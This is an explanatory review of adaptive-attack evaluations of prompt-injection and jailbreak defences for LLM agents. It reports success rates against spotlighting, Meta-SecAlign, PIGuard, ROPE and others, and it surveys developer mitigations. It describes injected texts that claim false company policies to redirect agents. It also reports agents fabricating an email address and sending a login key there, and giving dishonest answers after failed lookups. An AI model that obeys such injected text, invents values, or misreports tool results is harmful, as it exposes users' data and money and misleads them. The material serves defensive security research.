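A low attack success rate may only mean that the tester used attacks the defence was built to stop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some defences targeted prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful material from the model.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored them against the defended model, and used the most promising ones to write more. Depending on the test, the attacker was a search program, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a method that used the defended model's internal calculations, or a person. More than 500 people took part in a competition.

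Attack success rose above 90% for most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. Against spotlighting, it rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95%, and against Meta-SecAlign it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four classifiers that screen text for attacks failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. In a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

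Several of the successful texts made false claims about rules. One said that company policy required an extra step before the agent could do what the user wanted. An agent that treats this as true can carry out the harmful step while still trying to complete the user's task, so repeating the user's request doesn't help much.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, detailed feedback that an outsider might not get. Their success rates therefore show what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often attacks succeed in daily use. The tests also differed between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. But they are a strong reason not to conclude that a defence works just because fixed attacks almost never succeed against it. Earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks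 on LLM Agents*, had bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

None of the 12 defences restricted actions by provenance. Some defences that do have since been tested against a weaker adaptive attacker, which Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built in *AutoDojo* so that such tests would take few resources and be repeatable. A language model revises the attack over a few rounds, given only each version's success rate. The table combines results from that attacker with those of Nasr and colleagues.

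| Defence | Tested by | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Nasr and colleagues | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, GPT-4o mini | Ma, Li and colleagues | 0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT, Qwen3 235B | Ma, Xiao and colleagues | 7.1% | 28.5% |
| CounterSteer, GPT-OSS-20B | Russinovich | 14.7% | 17.5% |
| ROPE, four models | Ma, Xiao and colleagues | 0.2% to 0.3% | almost unchanged on the three retested |

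ROPE and CounterSteer held up well, but their developers ran these tests and gave the attacker only six rounds. An attacker with a larger budget or a group of skilled people might do better. There is more reason to expect ROPE to withstand stronger attacks because its final check doesn't depend on wording, though an attacker can still aim for something it doesn't check. Of the 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE, 23 put the harm in the agent's reply to the user and 21 put it in a message to someone the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let the agent take a sensitive value from text that an attacker could write.

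Ma, Li and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the action unspecified, for example by telling the agent to do whatever an email said. Protection therefore depends partly on how specific the user's request is.

Other researchers have started to develop a defence and its attacker together, as in *CoDeL* (2026) and *CoER* (2026). This addresses a weakness of SecAlign, which is trained only on simple attacks written in advance. Kariyappa and colleagues' PIPES, which checks what content each source is allowed to provide, has also held up against an adaptive attacker.

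### What developers can do

**Permission to read can be separated from permission to act.** An agent that only summarises email doesn't need a payment tool, and without one it can't pay Mallory. The closest evidence is from tests of Tool Filter, which uses a model to choose the tools a task needs before the agent starts. In Yu, Cheng and Liu's tests, it cut the attack success rate from 22–30% to 6–8%. With Tool Filter, one model completed 3 percentage points more ordinary tasks, and the other two completed 5 and 11 points fewer. The drop was much larger on AgentDyn, where it is harder to predict which tools a task will need, and agents with Tool Filter completed fewer than one in five tasks.

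Any ability to send data out, such as visiting a web address, should count as permission to act, since ShadowLeak needed no other way to send data out when it leaked an inbox. An agent that pays invoices still needs the payment tool and can use it to send the wrong amount.

Software can check consequential values against a designated record. For an invoice, it could compare the payee and amount with the purchase order and ask the manager about any difference. Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents which sources were authoritative roughly halved the success rate of task tampering without reducing how many ordinary tasks they completed. ROPE enforces the same idea in software. In its tests, GPT-4o mini completed 18.3% of ordinary tasks when every sensitive value had to come from the user's request, half as many as with rules suited to each task. When any value the agent had found was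 acceptable, the attack success rate rose to 30.6%.

If the agent had asked a person instead of refusing, the user could have paid the electricity bill. Asking takes the person's time, however, and works only if they check the value against something other than the text the agent read.

One defence is to make tool failures explicit. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest responses when a failed lookup returned an error status, but many when it returned "ok" with an unusable value. Adding explicit errors takes some programming work, and a bad rule could label a good result as a failure.

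Defences often remove or hide text, and the agent may then invent what is missing. Ma, Xiao and colleagues compared ROPE with PFI, a provenance defence that hides untrusted values from the model that plans the actions. In one task, the model couldn't see the email address it needed, so it made one up and sent a login key there. A notice that the address was unavailable, with an instruction to stop, might have prevented this, but the researchers didn't test one.

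**Requiring the agent to report conflicts** has the weakest evidence of the four defences. Agents rarely mention conflicts unprompted, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, an instruction to disclose them barely changed how often models adopted false results. When the results were correct, the instruction lowered accuracy by at most two points, but a similar instruction made one of the small models Varlamov and colleagues tested reject most of the correct answers from its tools.

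Software can report some conflicts more reliably. If the email lists $4,800 and the purchase order lists $480, a program can show the manager both figures whether or not the model mentions them. The program needs a record of where each value came from and which evidence supports or contradicts it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests this whole process, so developers would have to measure themselves how many errors the reports catch and how many false alarms they raise.
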